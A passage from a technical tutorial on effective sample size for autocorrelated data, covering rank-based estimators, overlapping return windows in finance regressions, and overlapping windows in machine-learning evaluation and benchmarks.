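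1. Split the record into two halves and treat them as separate chains.
2. Rank all the values together and replace each rank with the matching quantile of a normal distribution.
3. Compute the autocorrelations of each half, dividing by the full length of the half at every lag, and combine them. If the halves have different means, this adds a constant to the autocorrelation at every lag.
4. Apply Geyer's positive and monotone sequences to get tau.
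5. Divide n by tau, and limit the result to n log₁₀ n, which is 3,000 for 1,000 values.

Using ranks makes the result meaningful even for data with infinite variance, unlike ordinary autocorrelations. In the Gaussian example, ranking makes little difference, and the average result is again close to 111. The limit in the last step matters only for series with strong negative autocorrelation, where n_eff can exceed n.

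To get n_eff for a quantile, Vehtari and colleagues replace each value with 1 if it lies below the quantile and 0 otherwise, then compute n_eff for the mean of that series. They call the smaller n_eff of the 5% and 95% quantiles the "tail" effective sample size. In their simulations the tails often had a lower n_eff than the centre, but in the AR(1) record the 5% quantile has a tau of about 4.2 and an n_eff of about 240, more than twice that of the mean. A forecaster estimating a risk would similarly apply any of these estimators to the series of losses instead of the original values.

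They also recommend a total n_eff of at least 400 across four chains, or 50 for each half-chain, before trusting the estimated variances and autocorrelations. Each half of the example record has an n_eff of about 56. The record would need 3,600 values to reach a total of 400.

### Short records, trends and seasons

Most of these estimators give too small a tau, and so too large an n_eff, when the record is short. One cause is the use of an estimated mean, which Wolff shows lowers the variance and each autocovariance by about the long-run variance divided by n. With 1,000 values and rho = 0.8, this lowers each autocorrelation by about 0.009 and the windowed tau by about 5%. With 100 values, each autocorrelation falls by about 0.09, and Sokal's rule gives a tau of roughly 6 instead of 9. Wolff corrects for this by multiplying the long-run variance by 1 + (2M + 1)/n, which would raise the estimate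 to about 8.

The loss is larger with long memory. *Bias corrected minimum distance estimator for short and long memory processes* (2018) compares the true autocovariances of a long-memory series with their average estimates from 100 values, and finds them far apart at all lags. The Hurst exponent in that example is 0.8, so the variance of the sample mean is roughly a sixth of the variance of one value, and every autocovariance estimate is too low by about that amount on average.

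Another cause is that a short record may not show the slowest variation at all. If users already know the longest time scale of their system, *pyerrors* (2022), a software package for physics simulations, can correct for this by attaching an exponential tail with that time scale to the estimated ACF. Forecasters seldom know this time scale. For short records, emcee's tutorial suggests fitting a parametric model of the autocorrelations. This worked in its example even when the record was about as long as tau, but the tutorial does not claim that it works in general.

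A trend, by contrast, lowers the estimate of n_eff. Adding a straight-line trend with the same variance as the AR(1) series to the 1,000 values keeps the sample autocorrelations positive for about 370 lags. Sokal's window and Geyer's sequences then both give a tau of roughly 175, and n_eff falls from 111 to about 6. Removing the trend first restores the 111, but this is justified only if the drift is known not to be part of the random process. If the drift is a slow natural swing that will reverse, 6 is closer to the true value.

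Stan splits the record because this helps to detect drift, as its *Posterior Analysis* explains. It then computes R-hat, which compares the spread of all the values with the spread within each half and is near 1 if the halves agree. With the trend above, R-hat is about 1.5, far above the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues allow. That threshold is strict for a single record, though, because a stationary AR(1) record with 1,000 values and rho = 0.8 exceeds it by chance about a quarter of the time.

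Seasonal cycles also distort the estimate. Suppose hourly data consist of the AR(1) series plus a daily sine wave of equal variance. The wave averages out over whole days but doubles the total variance, so the correct tau for the mean falls from 9 to 4.5. Geyer's rule gives 7.2 because it stops after lag 7, when the wave turns the autocorrelations negative. Subtracting the average for each hour of the day avoids the problem.

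### Several variables at once

A record with p variables has p separate effective sample sizes. Vats, Flegal and Jones (2015), in *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, define a joint one:

n_eff = n × (|Λ| / |Σ|)^(1/p)

Λ is the covariance matrix of the variables at one time, Σ is the matrix version of the long-run variance, and the bars denote determinants. *Efficient and Fast Sampling from Arbitrary Probability Kernels using Sliced Gibbs Sampler* (2026) describes the ratio as comparing two volumes, which the exponent 1/p converts to a rate per observation. For two independent series of 1,000 values, one with rho = 0.8 and the other pure noise, the joint n_eff is 1,000 × (1/9)^(1/2) = 333, the geometric mean of their separate effective sample sizes, 111 and 1,000.

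Many researchers report the smallest single-series n_eff instead. In simulations for *Multivariate initial sequence estimators in Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2017), this substantially underestimated the joint n_eff. The joint n_eff is suited to a confidence region for all the means together, but for the mean of the first series alone, the effective sample size is still 111.

The same theory gives the n_eff needed for a chosen precision. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia calculate that a 95% confidence interval for one mean has a width of 5% of the standard deviation when n_eff is 6,146. A joint confidence region of the same relative size requires an n_eff of 8,123 for three variables and 8,831 for ten. For the single mean, an AR(1) series with rho = 0.8 would need about 55,000 values. A 1,000-point record of that series gives an interval whose width is 37% of the standard deviation.

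### Comparisons and choice of estimator

Thompson compared four methods on only seven series, whose tau ranged from about 2 to about 200, using stretches of 10 to 500,000 values. The autoregressive fit generally converged fastest, followed by the initial convex sequence, batch means and a regression on the spectrum, which sometimes failed to produce an estimate. All four usually underestimated tau on short stretches, except on the oscillating AR(2) series. The series included an AR(1) with volatility clustering, but Thompson chose all seven to resemble the simulation output she usually works with.

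Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia tested other methods on a credit-risk model with 19 coefficients. They repeated the simulation 500 times with 200,000 steps each, and estimated the joint n_eff:

| Method | Average n_eff | With strongest lugsail correction | Seconds, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch means | 3,784 | 3,430 | 0.10 |
| Bartlett weights | 3,770 | 3,372 | 0.89 |
| Initial sequence | 3,516 | none | 16.4 |

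The true value is unknown, but the uncorrected estimates from batch means and Bartlett weights fell towards a stable level as the simulations grew longer, which suggests that they are too high in short simulations. The results differ by about 12%, which matters little with thousands of effective observations but much more with 111. Vehtari and colleagues found Geyer's truncation more stable than lugsail weights in their own experiments. Flegal and Kurtz-Garcia prefer lugsail corrections for strongly correlated data, partly to save computing time, which is irrelevant for a single series of 1,000 values.

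Physicists have compared windows with batch means, which they call binning. For the 1,000-point record, Wolff's formulas imply that the error bar of the mean is uncertain by about 14% with the best window and 20% with the best batch length, 34 values. *Dynamical Twisted Mass Fermions with Light Quarks* (2008) reports that binning gave systematically smaller error bars than Wolff's method in simulations of quarks, and it adopts Wolff's method.

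The lag-one plug-in is adequate and precise for a series whose autocorrelations fall geometrically from the first lag. A slow signal with measurement noise needs an autoregression with several lags or a wide window, along with a plot of tau(M). Geyer's sequences suit series with positive, steadily falling autocorrelations, and Stan's ranked version is also more robust to heavy tails. Oscillating series need an autoregressive fit or batches much longer than the cycle. If the record is shorter than about 50 tau, no method can reliably estimate tau from the data alone, and a range of plausible values of n_eff is more useful than a single estimate.

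## Overlapping windows: long-horizon returns

Overlap alone can make data dependent. Even if monthly stock returns are independent, two-year returns computed every month are strongly correlated, because neighbouring ones share most of their months. The window length then determines the ACF, so there is no need to estimate it. Overlapping windows are common in finance, where researchers study returns over several years but have only a few decades of data.

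### The mean of overlapping returns

Suppose one-month logarithmic returns are independent and have variance σ². The return over h months is the sum of h monthly returns, so its variance is hσ². Two windows that start j months apart share h − j months if j is less than h. Only the shared months contribute to the covariance, which is (h − j)σ². Dividing by hσ² gives the autocorrelation

r(j) = 1 − j/h

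for j below h, and zero from lag h onwards. These autocorrelations add up to (h − 1)/2, so

tau = 1 + 2 × (h − 1)/2 = h

The n overlapping windows are therefore worth n/h independent ones when estimating the mean.

With h = 24, 75 years of monthly data (900 months) give 877 overlapping two-year returns, and neighbouring returns have a correlation of 23/24, or 0.96. The exact formula, with the weights 1 − k/n, gives an n_eff of 36.9. Cutting the record into disjoint two-year periods gives 37 independent returns, so overlap adds nothing to the estimate of the mean. This is because almost every month appears in 24 of the overlapping windows, which makes the mean of the overlapping returns nearly 24 times the average monthly return. Treating the 877 returns as independent would make the standard error 4.9 times too small.

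Overlap can also make performance look persistent. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) considers 36-month average returns, updated every month. If the monthly returns are independent, successive averages have a correlation of 35/36 but contain no information about next month's return.

### Variance and skewness

Overlap does help in estimating a variance. If the returns are Gaussian and their mean is known, the autocorrelations of the squared deviations are the squares of those above, (1 − j/h)². Adding them up gives

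tau = (2h² + 1)/(3h)

For h = 24 this is 16.0, so the 877 overlapping returns are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, compared with 37 for the disjoint returns. Overlapping windows do better because a squared two-year return contains the product of every pair of monthly returns in its window, and disjoint windows miss the pairs that straddle a boundary. The ratio of the two effective sample sizes is about 3h²/(2h² + 1), which is 1.33 for h = 2 and never exceeds 1.5. For the skewness of Gaussian returns, which depends on cubes, the corresponding limit is 2.

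If the analyst is sure that the monthly returns are independent, a much better method is to multiply the monthly variance by 24. That estimate uses all 900 months and has an n_eff of 900. Long returns are useful when independence is in doubt, since even weak autocorrelation between months can change the two-year variance considerably.

If the mean is unknown, Zięba's formula implies that the variance estimate from the overlapping returns is too low by 1/36.9, or 2.7%, on average. *Unbiased weighted variance and skewness estimators for overlapping returns* gives corrected versions.

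Insurers in the European Union face this problem when they set their capital. The Solvency II rules require them to remain solvent in 99.5% of one-year outcomes. *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data* (2019) explains that insurers need annual changes in market prices and interest rates to calibrate their models. Thirty years of monthly records give 349 overlapping annual changes, which are equivalent to about 29 independent annual changes for estimating the mean and 44 for estimating the variance. The rule concerns an outcome expected once in 200 years.

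### Errors of multi-step forecasts

Forecasts several steps ahead also have overlapping errors. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus an innovation, and the best forecast at any horizon is the current value, so the error of an H-step forecast is the sum of the next H innovations. Forecasts made j steps apart share H − j innovations, so their errors have autocorrelation 1 − j/H, the same as overlapping returns.

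In an AR(1) process the error of the best H-step forecast is a weighted sum of the same H innovations:

e_{t+H} + rho · e_{t+H−1} + … + rho^{H−1} · e_{t+1}

Any stationary series behaves similarly. The errors of the best linear H-step forecast are at most a moving average of order H − 1, so they are uncorrelated from lag H onwards. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) calls this result well established. One-step errors are therefore uncorrelated, but at longer horizons even a perfect model can have autocorrelated losses. Correlation at lag H or beyond suggests that the forecast can still be improved.

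The table gives the effective sample size of 18,000 consecutive forecasts for estimating the risk under squared loss, assuming Gaussian innovations and the best possible forecast.

| Horizon H | AR(1), rho = 0.8 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 12,200 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 6,090 | 5,290 |
| 24 | 3,950 | 1,120 |

As the horizon H grows, the effective sample size levels off for the AR(1) process, because the best long-horizon forecast is close to the mean of the series. For the random walk, it keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/H.

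Errors at different horizons are also correlated if the forecasts start from the same point. In a random walk, the errors 23 and 24 steps ahead have a correlation of √(23/24), or 0.98. Counting all 24 horizons as separate observations would turn 18,000 forecasts into 432,000 errors with little additional information.

### Shared inputs, shared targets and persistence

Neighbouring windows can be dependent because they share inputs, because they share targets, or because the series itself is persistent. Simple Gaussian examples, all concerning the risk under squared loss, isolate each cause.

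| Cause of dependence | Example | tau |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Independent returns; the forecast for next month is the average of the last 36 | 1.02 |
| Shared targets | Independent returns; the forecast for the next 24 months is their known mean | 16.0 |
| Persistence | AR(1) with rho = 0.8; the forecast for the next value is the known mean | 4.56 |

In these examples, shared inputs barely reduce the effective sample size, although successive forecasts share 35 of their 36 inputs. A stride of 24 would remove the overlap between targets but not the persistence of a series.

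Shared targets and persistence interact when a forecaster estimates the slope of a regression. Suppose the forecaster regresses h-month returns on a predictor such as the dividend yield (dividends divided by the share price). The error of the estimated slope is proportional to an average of products, each the predictor's deviation from its mean times the error of the return. If the predictor has autocorrelation r_x(j) and does not predict returns, these products have the autocorrelation r_x(j) × (1 − j/h), and so

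tau for the slope = 1 + 2 Σ r_x(j)(1 − j/h)

The 877 overlapping two-year returns can then be worth very different numbers of independent observations:

| Monthly autocorrelation of an AR(1) predictor | n_eff for the slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 877 |
| 0.8 | 120 |
| 0.996 | 38 |

Disjoint periods give 37 in every case, so overlap helps greatly when the predictor changes completely every month and hardly at all when it barely moves. Boudoukh and Richardson derived formulas for such comparisons in *The Statistics of Long-Horizon Regressions Revisited* (1994).

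The last row of the table is typical of valuation measures such as the dividend yield. Some predictors are themselves rolling sums, such as volatility over the past year. According to *Long-Horizon Return Predictability from Realized Volatility in Pure-Jump Point Processes* (2022), this aggregation strengthens the predictor's autocorrelation and makes spurious findings more likely.

### Standard errors for overlapping data

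Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, studied contracts that fix an exchange rate three months in advance. They had weekly data, so each contract was still running when the next twelve began. Other researchers adopted similar designs to get larger samples. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* (1986), for example, samples 15-day, 30-day and 90-day forward rates every week.

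Hansen and Hodrick kept the ordinary least-squares slope and changed its standard error. Their formula adds up the estimated autocovariances at the lags where the windows overlap and omits those at longer lags. This is the same truncated sum used to estimate n_eff, except that theory gives the cut-off. In small samples the estimated variance can be negative, so the standard error can't be computed.

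The Newey–West estimator avoids negative variances, but with 24 lags and h = 24 its weights reduce tau from 24 to 16.3 even when the autocorrelations are known exactly. *Cross-Market Alpha* (2026) calculates that the t-statistic of a mean return is inflated by a factor of 1.17 for five-day returns and 1.21 for 21-day returns. Among 75 trading signals, the median ratio of the 21-day to the one-day t-statistic was 1.34, so this inflation accounts for most of the apparent strengthening at longer horizons.

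Harri's (1999) dissertation, *Overlapping data and hedge funds*, compared Newey–West with generalised least squares (GLS), which uses the correlations between errors to estimate the slope itself more precisely. In simulations, Newey–West gave considerably more variable estimates than GLS and had less power to detect real effects. Its tests also rejected true hypotheses at the wrong rate, even with 1,000 observations. Harri and Brorsen (2009), in *The overlapping data problem*, criticise applied work for using inefficient estimators and advise on which one to choose.

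However, GLS has a serious limit for forecasters. It combines observations from different dates, so an error from one date can end up in the same term as a later predictor that depends on it. Harri concludes that GLS is no longer the preferred method if the predictors include past values of the target, as they do in most forecasting models. The choice between GLS and ordinary least squares is still controversial for exchange rates. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024) argues that ordinary least squares may be the inconsistent method in that setting. When the paper applies its own version of GLS, the well-known negative relation between forward premiums and later currency movements becomes positive.

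### Do long horizons make returns more predictable?

In regressions of US stock returns on the dividend yield, the slope and the R² (the share of variance explained) increase with the horizon. Many economists took this as strong evidence that long-run returns are predictable. *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, working paper 2005, journal version 2008) showed that the same pattern arises without any predictability.

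In their explanation, a single unusual annual return appears in five of the overlapping five-year returns, and the dividend yield hardly changes between the starts of those five windows. The unusual return is therefore paired with almost the same predictor value five times, and it moves the five-year slope about five times as far as the one-year slope. When the dividend yield has an annual autocorrelation of 0.953, the theoretical correlation is 0.988 between the one-year and two-year slopes and 0.945 between the one-year and five-year slopes.

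They then simulated 75 years of data 100,000 times with no predictability. The slopes rose or fell steadily across all five horizons in 66% of the simulations, whereas five independent estimates would do so less than 2% of the time. The simulated ratios also closely matched those in the data for 1926–2004:

| Horizon | Slope relative to one year, simulated average | Slope relative to one year, actual data |
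|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.93 | 1.96 |
| 3 years | 2.80 | 2.98 |
| 4 years | 3.59 | 3.53 |
| 5 years | 4.32 | 3.99 |

Persistence is essential to this result. When the simulated predictor had no autocorrelation, only 6% of the simulations gave a steady pattern.

The slope formula gives a tau of 4.6 for five-year returns and this dividend yield, so 75 overlapping annual observations are worth about 16 independent ones, barely more than the 15 disjoint periods. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2019), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, also conclude that overlap brings "only marginal benefit" and that the usual adjustments leave t-statistics greatly overstated.

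The pattern of slopes cannot settle whether returns are predictable, because a standard model in which the dividend yield does predict returns gives a similar pattern. In tests of all horizons together, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw found no significant result at the 10% level for the usual predictors once they used simulated distributions. Two newer predictors, the net payout yield and the share of equity in new issues, were significant. Long horizons can have advantages that an effective sample size does not measure, for instance when measurement error hides a relation in monthly data.

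### Corrections in small samples

Since the overlap is known, one can remove it instead of estimating its effects. Richardson and Smith (1991), in *Tests of Financial Models in the Presence of Overlapping Observations*, model the dependence explicitly, which is precise but requires strong assumptions, such as uncorrelated returns with constant variance.

Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, show that regressing one-period returns on a transformed predictor gives the same slope as the overlapping regression. The overlapping slope is a weighted sum of long returns, and each long return is a sum of one-period returns, so the terms can be grouped by period. The transformed predictor for each period is built from the sum of the original predictor over all windows that contain that period. The errors of the new regression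 no longer overlap, so ordinary standard errors are much more accurate.

They tested the method in 50,000 simulations of unpredictable returns, with an AR(1) predictor whose rho was 0.8. The table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true slope.

| Standard error | 250 periods, 3-period returns | 100 periods, 12-period returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring overlap | 78.2% | 57.9% |
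| Newey–West, lags equal to the return length | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Hansen–Hodrick | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, transformed regression | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The slope formula explains the first row. With 12-period returns tau is 5.9, so an ordinary standard error is 2.4 times too small, and the interval should cover the true slope about 58% of the time. The 89 overlapping returns are equivalent to only 15 independent ones. That is too few to estimate 11 autocovariances reliably, so the Hansen–Hodrick and Newey–West intervals remain too narrow.

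The transformed regression is less reliable when returns are predictable. In simulations where the predictor explained 20% of the variance of one-period returns, its coverage for 12-period returns fell to 83.5%, compared with 72.7% for Newey–West on the original regression. It also requires one-period returns, so Hansen and Hodrick, who had no prices for one-week contracts, could not have used it. The transformation does not correct the bias in the slope that arises when shocks to a persistent predictor coincide with shocks to returns.

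The choice of method can change whether a result is statistically significant. Britten-Jones and colleagues regressed the S&P 500's ten-year returns on its previous ten-year returns, using data for 1881–2008. The slope was −0.30 either way, but its t-statistic was −2.70 with Newey–West standard errors and −1.37 after the transformation. The Hansen–Hodrick formula gave no usable variance.

Researchers now often set significance thresholds by simulating data without predictability. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026) does this for a persistent predictor and finds that a Newey–West t-statistic has to exceed between 2.13 and 2.73, depending on the horizon, instead of the usual 1.96. The reliability of such thresholds depends on how well the simulated model matches the real data. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026) instead sorts its observations into several staggered samples, each with non-overlapping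 return windows, and runs a regression on each. Samples that start less than one horizon apart still overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

*Accounting for News* (2026) uses standard errors that allow for overlap, and adds a bootstrap that resamples whole calendar quarters, a check that leaves out one quarter at a time, and simulations. It still warns that its standard errors at the longest horizons are less well supported, because a decade holds only about ten separate one-year periods and five two-year periods.

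## Overlapping windows in testing and training machine-learning models

The ACF of overlapping returns follows from the number of months they share. Machine-learning researchers also test models on overlapping windows, but the dependence between test results varies with the model and the signal, so they have to measure it.

### Test windows and information in activity recognition

Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured this dependence for programs that recognise people's activities from motion-sensor data. They used two public datasets: WISDM, which contains phone recordings of 51 people performing 18 activities, and HARTH, which contains recordings of 22 people wearing a thigh sensor in daily life. They cut both datasets into 10-second windows, and WISDM also into 5-second windows, and varied the overlap between test windows from 0% to 75%. They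 compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with MiniROCKET, which uses short fixed filters to turn each window into thousands of features and fits a linear classifier to them. They tested each classifier only on people whose data it had not trained on.

Both classifiers label the same windows, so the comparison uses one number D per window. D is 1 if only the random forest is right, −1 if only MiniROCKET is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the random forest's accuracy minus MiniROCKET's. Pairing the results matters because classifiers tend to fail on the same windows. If two classifiers are each right 80% of the time and exactly one of them is right on 8% of windows, D has variance 0.08. Adding their separate variances would give 0.32 and a standard error twice as large.

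To allow for dependence, Shi and colleagues use Bartlett weights within each session, an unbroken stretch of recording:

Var(average of D) = (c/N²) × Σ_sessions [ Σ_t u_t² + 2 Σ_h (1 − h/(K+1)) Σ_t u_t u_{t+h} ]

Here N is the total number of windows, u is D minus its session average, and c is a small correction for estimating those averages. The lag h runs from 1 to K. At 75% overlap, each window shares data with the next three, and K is at least twice that number, or 6.

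They checked the method on simulated classifiers with equal accuracy, where a 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero 5% of the time.

| Overlap | False positives, windows treated as independent | False positives, dependence-robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

Shi and colleagues could not show that they had chosen K independently of their simulations, so they repeated the simulations with fresh random seeds. At 75% overlap, a test at the 5% level had a false-positive rate of 16.9% with the ordinary standard error and 7.9% with the robust one. A rate of 16.9% corresponds to a standard error about 1.4 times too small, or a tau of about 2. The robust method removes most of the error, but not all, probably in part because Bartlett weights shrink real correlations.

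On the real data, they measured the growth in information as the variance of the estimated difference for disjoint windows divided by its variance at 75% overlap.

| Data | Growth in test windows | Growth in information | Robust interval width relative to independent-data width |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM, 5 s | 3.97 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| WISDM, 10 s | 3.93 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| HARTH, 10 s | 3.95 | 1.75 | 1.66 |

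Overlapping the test windows in HARTH raises their number from 10,610 to 41,938, but the larger set is equivalent to only about 18,600 disjoint windows. Some sessions contributed windows only at higher overlaps, but the effective sample size still grew by a factor of 1.75 when the comparison was restricted to the 393 sessions present at every overlap.

Overlapping windows add information here, although they add none when estimating the mean of long returns. A long return is a sum, and disjoint windows already count every month. A classifier reduces each window to a yes or a no, which discards most of the signal, so a window that starts 2.5 seconds later can give a different result. The growth in effective sample size may be slightly overstated, since the robust method underestimates the variance at 75% overlap in the simulations.

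Dividing the number of windows by four would double the width of the interval, which is too much in all three cases. With disjoint WISDM windows, the robust interval is even narrower than the independent-data one, at 0.92 and 0.84 times its width, because subtracting session averages removes the differences between sessions. Subtracting them is legitimate only if the claim concerns these particular recordings.

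### The claim determines the unit of independence

Suppose the advantage of one classifier over the other varies from person to person. Then D for window t of person i is

D_it = Δ + b_i + e_it

where Δ is the average advantage, b_i is how far person i departs from it, and e_it is the remaining variation between windows. With I people and m windows each, the average of D has variance

Var(b)/I + tau × Var(e)/(I × m)

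where tau describes the dependence of e. More windows per person reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. If the claim is about the recordings at hand, the b_i are fixed facts about the people in them, and only the second term matters. If the claim is about new people, another group would have had different b_i, so the first term counts as well. In that case the independent units are the people.

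Shi and colleagues also simulated this situation. When the claim was about new people, treating windows as independent gave a false-positive rate of 72.4%, which implies a standard error about 5.5 times too small. The dependence-robust method still gave a rate of 66.2%, because it corrects only for correlation within sessions. Averaging D for each person and applying a t-test to those averages gave a rate of 5.5%.

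For claims about new recordings of the same people, the analysis averages the session means and treats sessions from the same person as dependent. The table gives the random forest's accuracy minus MiniROCKET's, in percentage points, for 10-second windows at 75% overlap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Claim about | WISDM | HARTH |
|---|---|---|
| These recordings | −9.65 (−10.10 to −9.20) | +0.07 (−0.36 to +0.50) |
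| New recordings, same people | −9.75 (−12.31 to −7.18) | −2.25 (−5.87 to +1.37) |
| New people | −9.38 (−11.81 to −6.95) | +0.07 (−4.55 to +4.69) |

MiniROCKET is clearly more accurate on WISDM, both for these recordings and for new people. On HARTH the estimated difference in accuracy is the same for both, but its variance is about a hundred times larger for new people. A user who read only the first row would conclude that the classifiers differ in accuracy by at most half a point, but for new people either could be ahead by more than four points.

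Inference about people has low power when the sample includes few people. In the simulations, a true difference of two points led to a significant result only 14.1% of the time. The window-level methods rejected the null hypothesis more often, but they also did so when there was no difference.

The choice of metric also affects how much we can learn from the data. Macro-F1 averages a score over activities and gives each the same weight, however rare. On HARTH, MiniROCKET leads by 13.2 points on macro-F1 for these recordings, with an interval 5.6 points wide, compared with 0.9 points for accuracy. Climbing and descending stairs account for more than half of that lead but only about 700 of the 41,938 windows.

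All of these intervals treat the trained classifiers as fixed, so they leave out the variation that retraining would cause. The audit also covers only two datasets and two kinds of classifier, and its numerical factors may not hold elsewhere.

*Towards Context-Aware Clinical Motion Understanding in Daily Living at Home* (2026) applies the same principle to Parkinson's disease. The task is to detect freezing of gait, a sudden inability to walk, and the paper's example plots show a prediction every half-second from two-second windows. The researchers calculate scores for each of 13 people and run significance tests on those scores. Two people had no windows with freezing, so the sample size for the main score is 11 people, regardless of the number of windows.

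### Four test spans in a forecasting benchmark

Shi and colleagues note that a single series, with no other people or recordings to sample from, supports only claims about that series over time, unless one adds assumptions about a wider population. Most forecasting benchmarks are of this kind, including ETTh1, the hourly record of an electricity transformer.

The standard test uses only the first 20 months of ETTh1, counted as 30 days each, which gives the 14,400 hours that *PESD-TSF* (2026) lists. Twelve months are for training, four for validation and four for testing, so the test period has 2,880 hours. According to *MixBench-TS* (2026), a test window may take its inputs from the preceding period, but its targets must lie inside the test period. A horizon H therefore gives 2,880 − H + 1 test windows.

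*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) lists 2,881 test examples for all horizons from 96 to 720. This matches the formula only if the horizon is ignored. The correct count at H = 720 is 2,161.

The last column below gives the effective sample size for the average test loss, as a number of independent windows. The calculation assumes that errors at different hours are independent and that the error at a given hour is the same whenever the forecast was made, so the losses of two windows j hours apart have a correlation of 1 − j/H.

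| Horizon (hours) | Test windows | Disjoint target spans | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 30 | 29.3 |
| 192 | 2,689 | 15 | 14.3 |
| 336 | 2,545 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 720 | 2,161 | 4 | 3.4 |

At the longest horizon, the overlapping windows have a slightly smaller effective sample size than the four disjoint ones. This is because hours in the middle of the test period appear in up to 720 windows, but the first and last hours appear in only one.

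The average loss can be precise even when the effective sample size is 3.4, because each window already averages 720 hours. If the errors were independent from hour to hour, that average would be quite accurate. In practice forecast errors tend to persist, so an analyst would need to estimate their autocorrelation from the hourly errors to judge the average's precision. Comparing two models on the same hours removes variation that affects both.

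Four spans are still too few for a test that makes no assumptions about the hours within them. Even if one model beat another on all four, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. The spans also come from consecutive months, so they cannot show how a model performs at other times of year.

Published differences between models are often small. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which three lightweight models have average squared errors of 0.403, 0.404 and 0.406 on ETTh1. Error bars can be misleading here because they usually do not measure how results vary between test periods. In *OliO*, Park and Lee (2026) report an error of 0.4587 ± 0.0069 for one model at the 720-hour horizon, where 0.0069 is the standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds. All three runs use the same 2,161 test windows, so the standard deviation does not measure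 how the error would change in another four months.

Ait Yahia and colleagues found that six of the code repositories they audited discard the last incomplete batch of test windows by default. With batches of 128, for example, this removes 113 of the 2,161 windows. If the test runs in time order, the last 113 hours would never count towards the score.

### More overlap in the training data

In training, the question is whether extra windows improve the model, rather than how precisely they measure its error. *Stable Multivariate Functional Time Series Prediction for Major Geomagnetic Indices* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field. Its method cuts each series into long windows, called patches, compresses each patch into a few numbers, and uses a linear regression to predict the next patch from the current one.

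The effect of overlap was tested on simulated series, not on geomagnetic data. Each of the 50 simulations had 90,000 points, and the first 54,000 were for training. Cutting these into patches of 300 points gives 180 patches without overlap and 896 with 80% overlap. The test procedure stayed the same throughout and scored every test point once.

| Measure | No overlap, 180 patches | 80% overlap, 896 patches |
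|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.723 | 0.529 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.578 | 0.406 |
| Average width of 95% prediction intervals | 5.79 | 2.75 |
| Share of intervals containing the outcome | 99.9% | 96.8% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger number of training patches, since the error of their regression shrinks as that number grows. The abstract describes this as enriching the "effective sample size", but 180 and 896 are nominal sample sizes. Consecutive patches share up to 240 of their 300 points, and this strong dependence is why the regression needed a small penalty on large coefficients to keep it stable.

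The experiment changed the training task as well as the number of patches. Without overlap, the regression learns how a patch relates to the one 300 steps later. With 80% overlap, it learns this for patches 60 steps apart, which is also the shift in the test. Part of the 26.8% reduction in error may therefore come from matching the training task to the test task. A cleaner comparison would keep the shift between input and target patches at 60 steps and vary only the interval between successive training pairs.

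The geomagnetic forecasts do not settle the matter because Yu and colleagues used only one overlap for each horizon, 87.5% for six-hour forecasts and 66.7% for 24-hour forecasts.

### Sweeps with different meanings of overlap

Several other studies from 2026 found no consistent benefit from overlap, but they did not all vary the same quantity. Park and Lee train a neural network in two stages. In the first stage, the network sees pairs of windows from the same series and learns how its internal representation of one window changes into that of the other. Overlap in their study is the share of values that the two windows in a pair have in common, and the number of pairs does not depend on the stride when this share varies.

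On a weather dataset, they tried seven overlaps from 0% to 100%. One network's error stayed between 0.2279 and 0.2299, while another's varied from 0.267 to 0.287 without a steady trend. In another experiment, they fixed the overlap at 50% and blanked out either the shared half of the second window or an unshared half. Averaged over 48 settings, the errors differed by only 0.22%. The gains from their method therefore do not seem to depend on the network receiving the same values twice, but the experiment has little bearing on how many windows to cut from a series.

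*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), which classifies and locates electrical faults, varies the stride. Increasing it from the default 5 milliseconds had mixed effects. A tree-based model gained more than 0.22 in Macro-F1 for 20-millisecond windows, even though a longer stride leaves fewer windows. As the stride increased, a neural network got worse at locating faults with 20- and 50-millisecond windows but was stable with 10-millisecond ones.

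In activity recognition, the way researchers split the data can make overlapping windows appear to help. Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows*, compared overlapping and disjoint windows under two kinds of validation, one that allows the same person's data in both the training and test sets and one that does not. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, notes that the gains credited to overlap disappear when the people in the test set are absent from the training set.

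Leakage is a likely explanation. At 75% overlap, a window shares data with three windows on each side. If a random 80% of windows go into the training set, the chance that all six neighbours of a test window are left out is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600. Almost every test window therefore shares data with the training set, and a model can score well by memorising that data. Forecasters avoid this by training on the earlier part of the series and testing on the later part.

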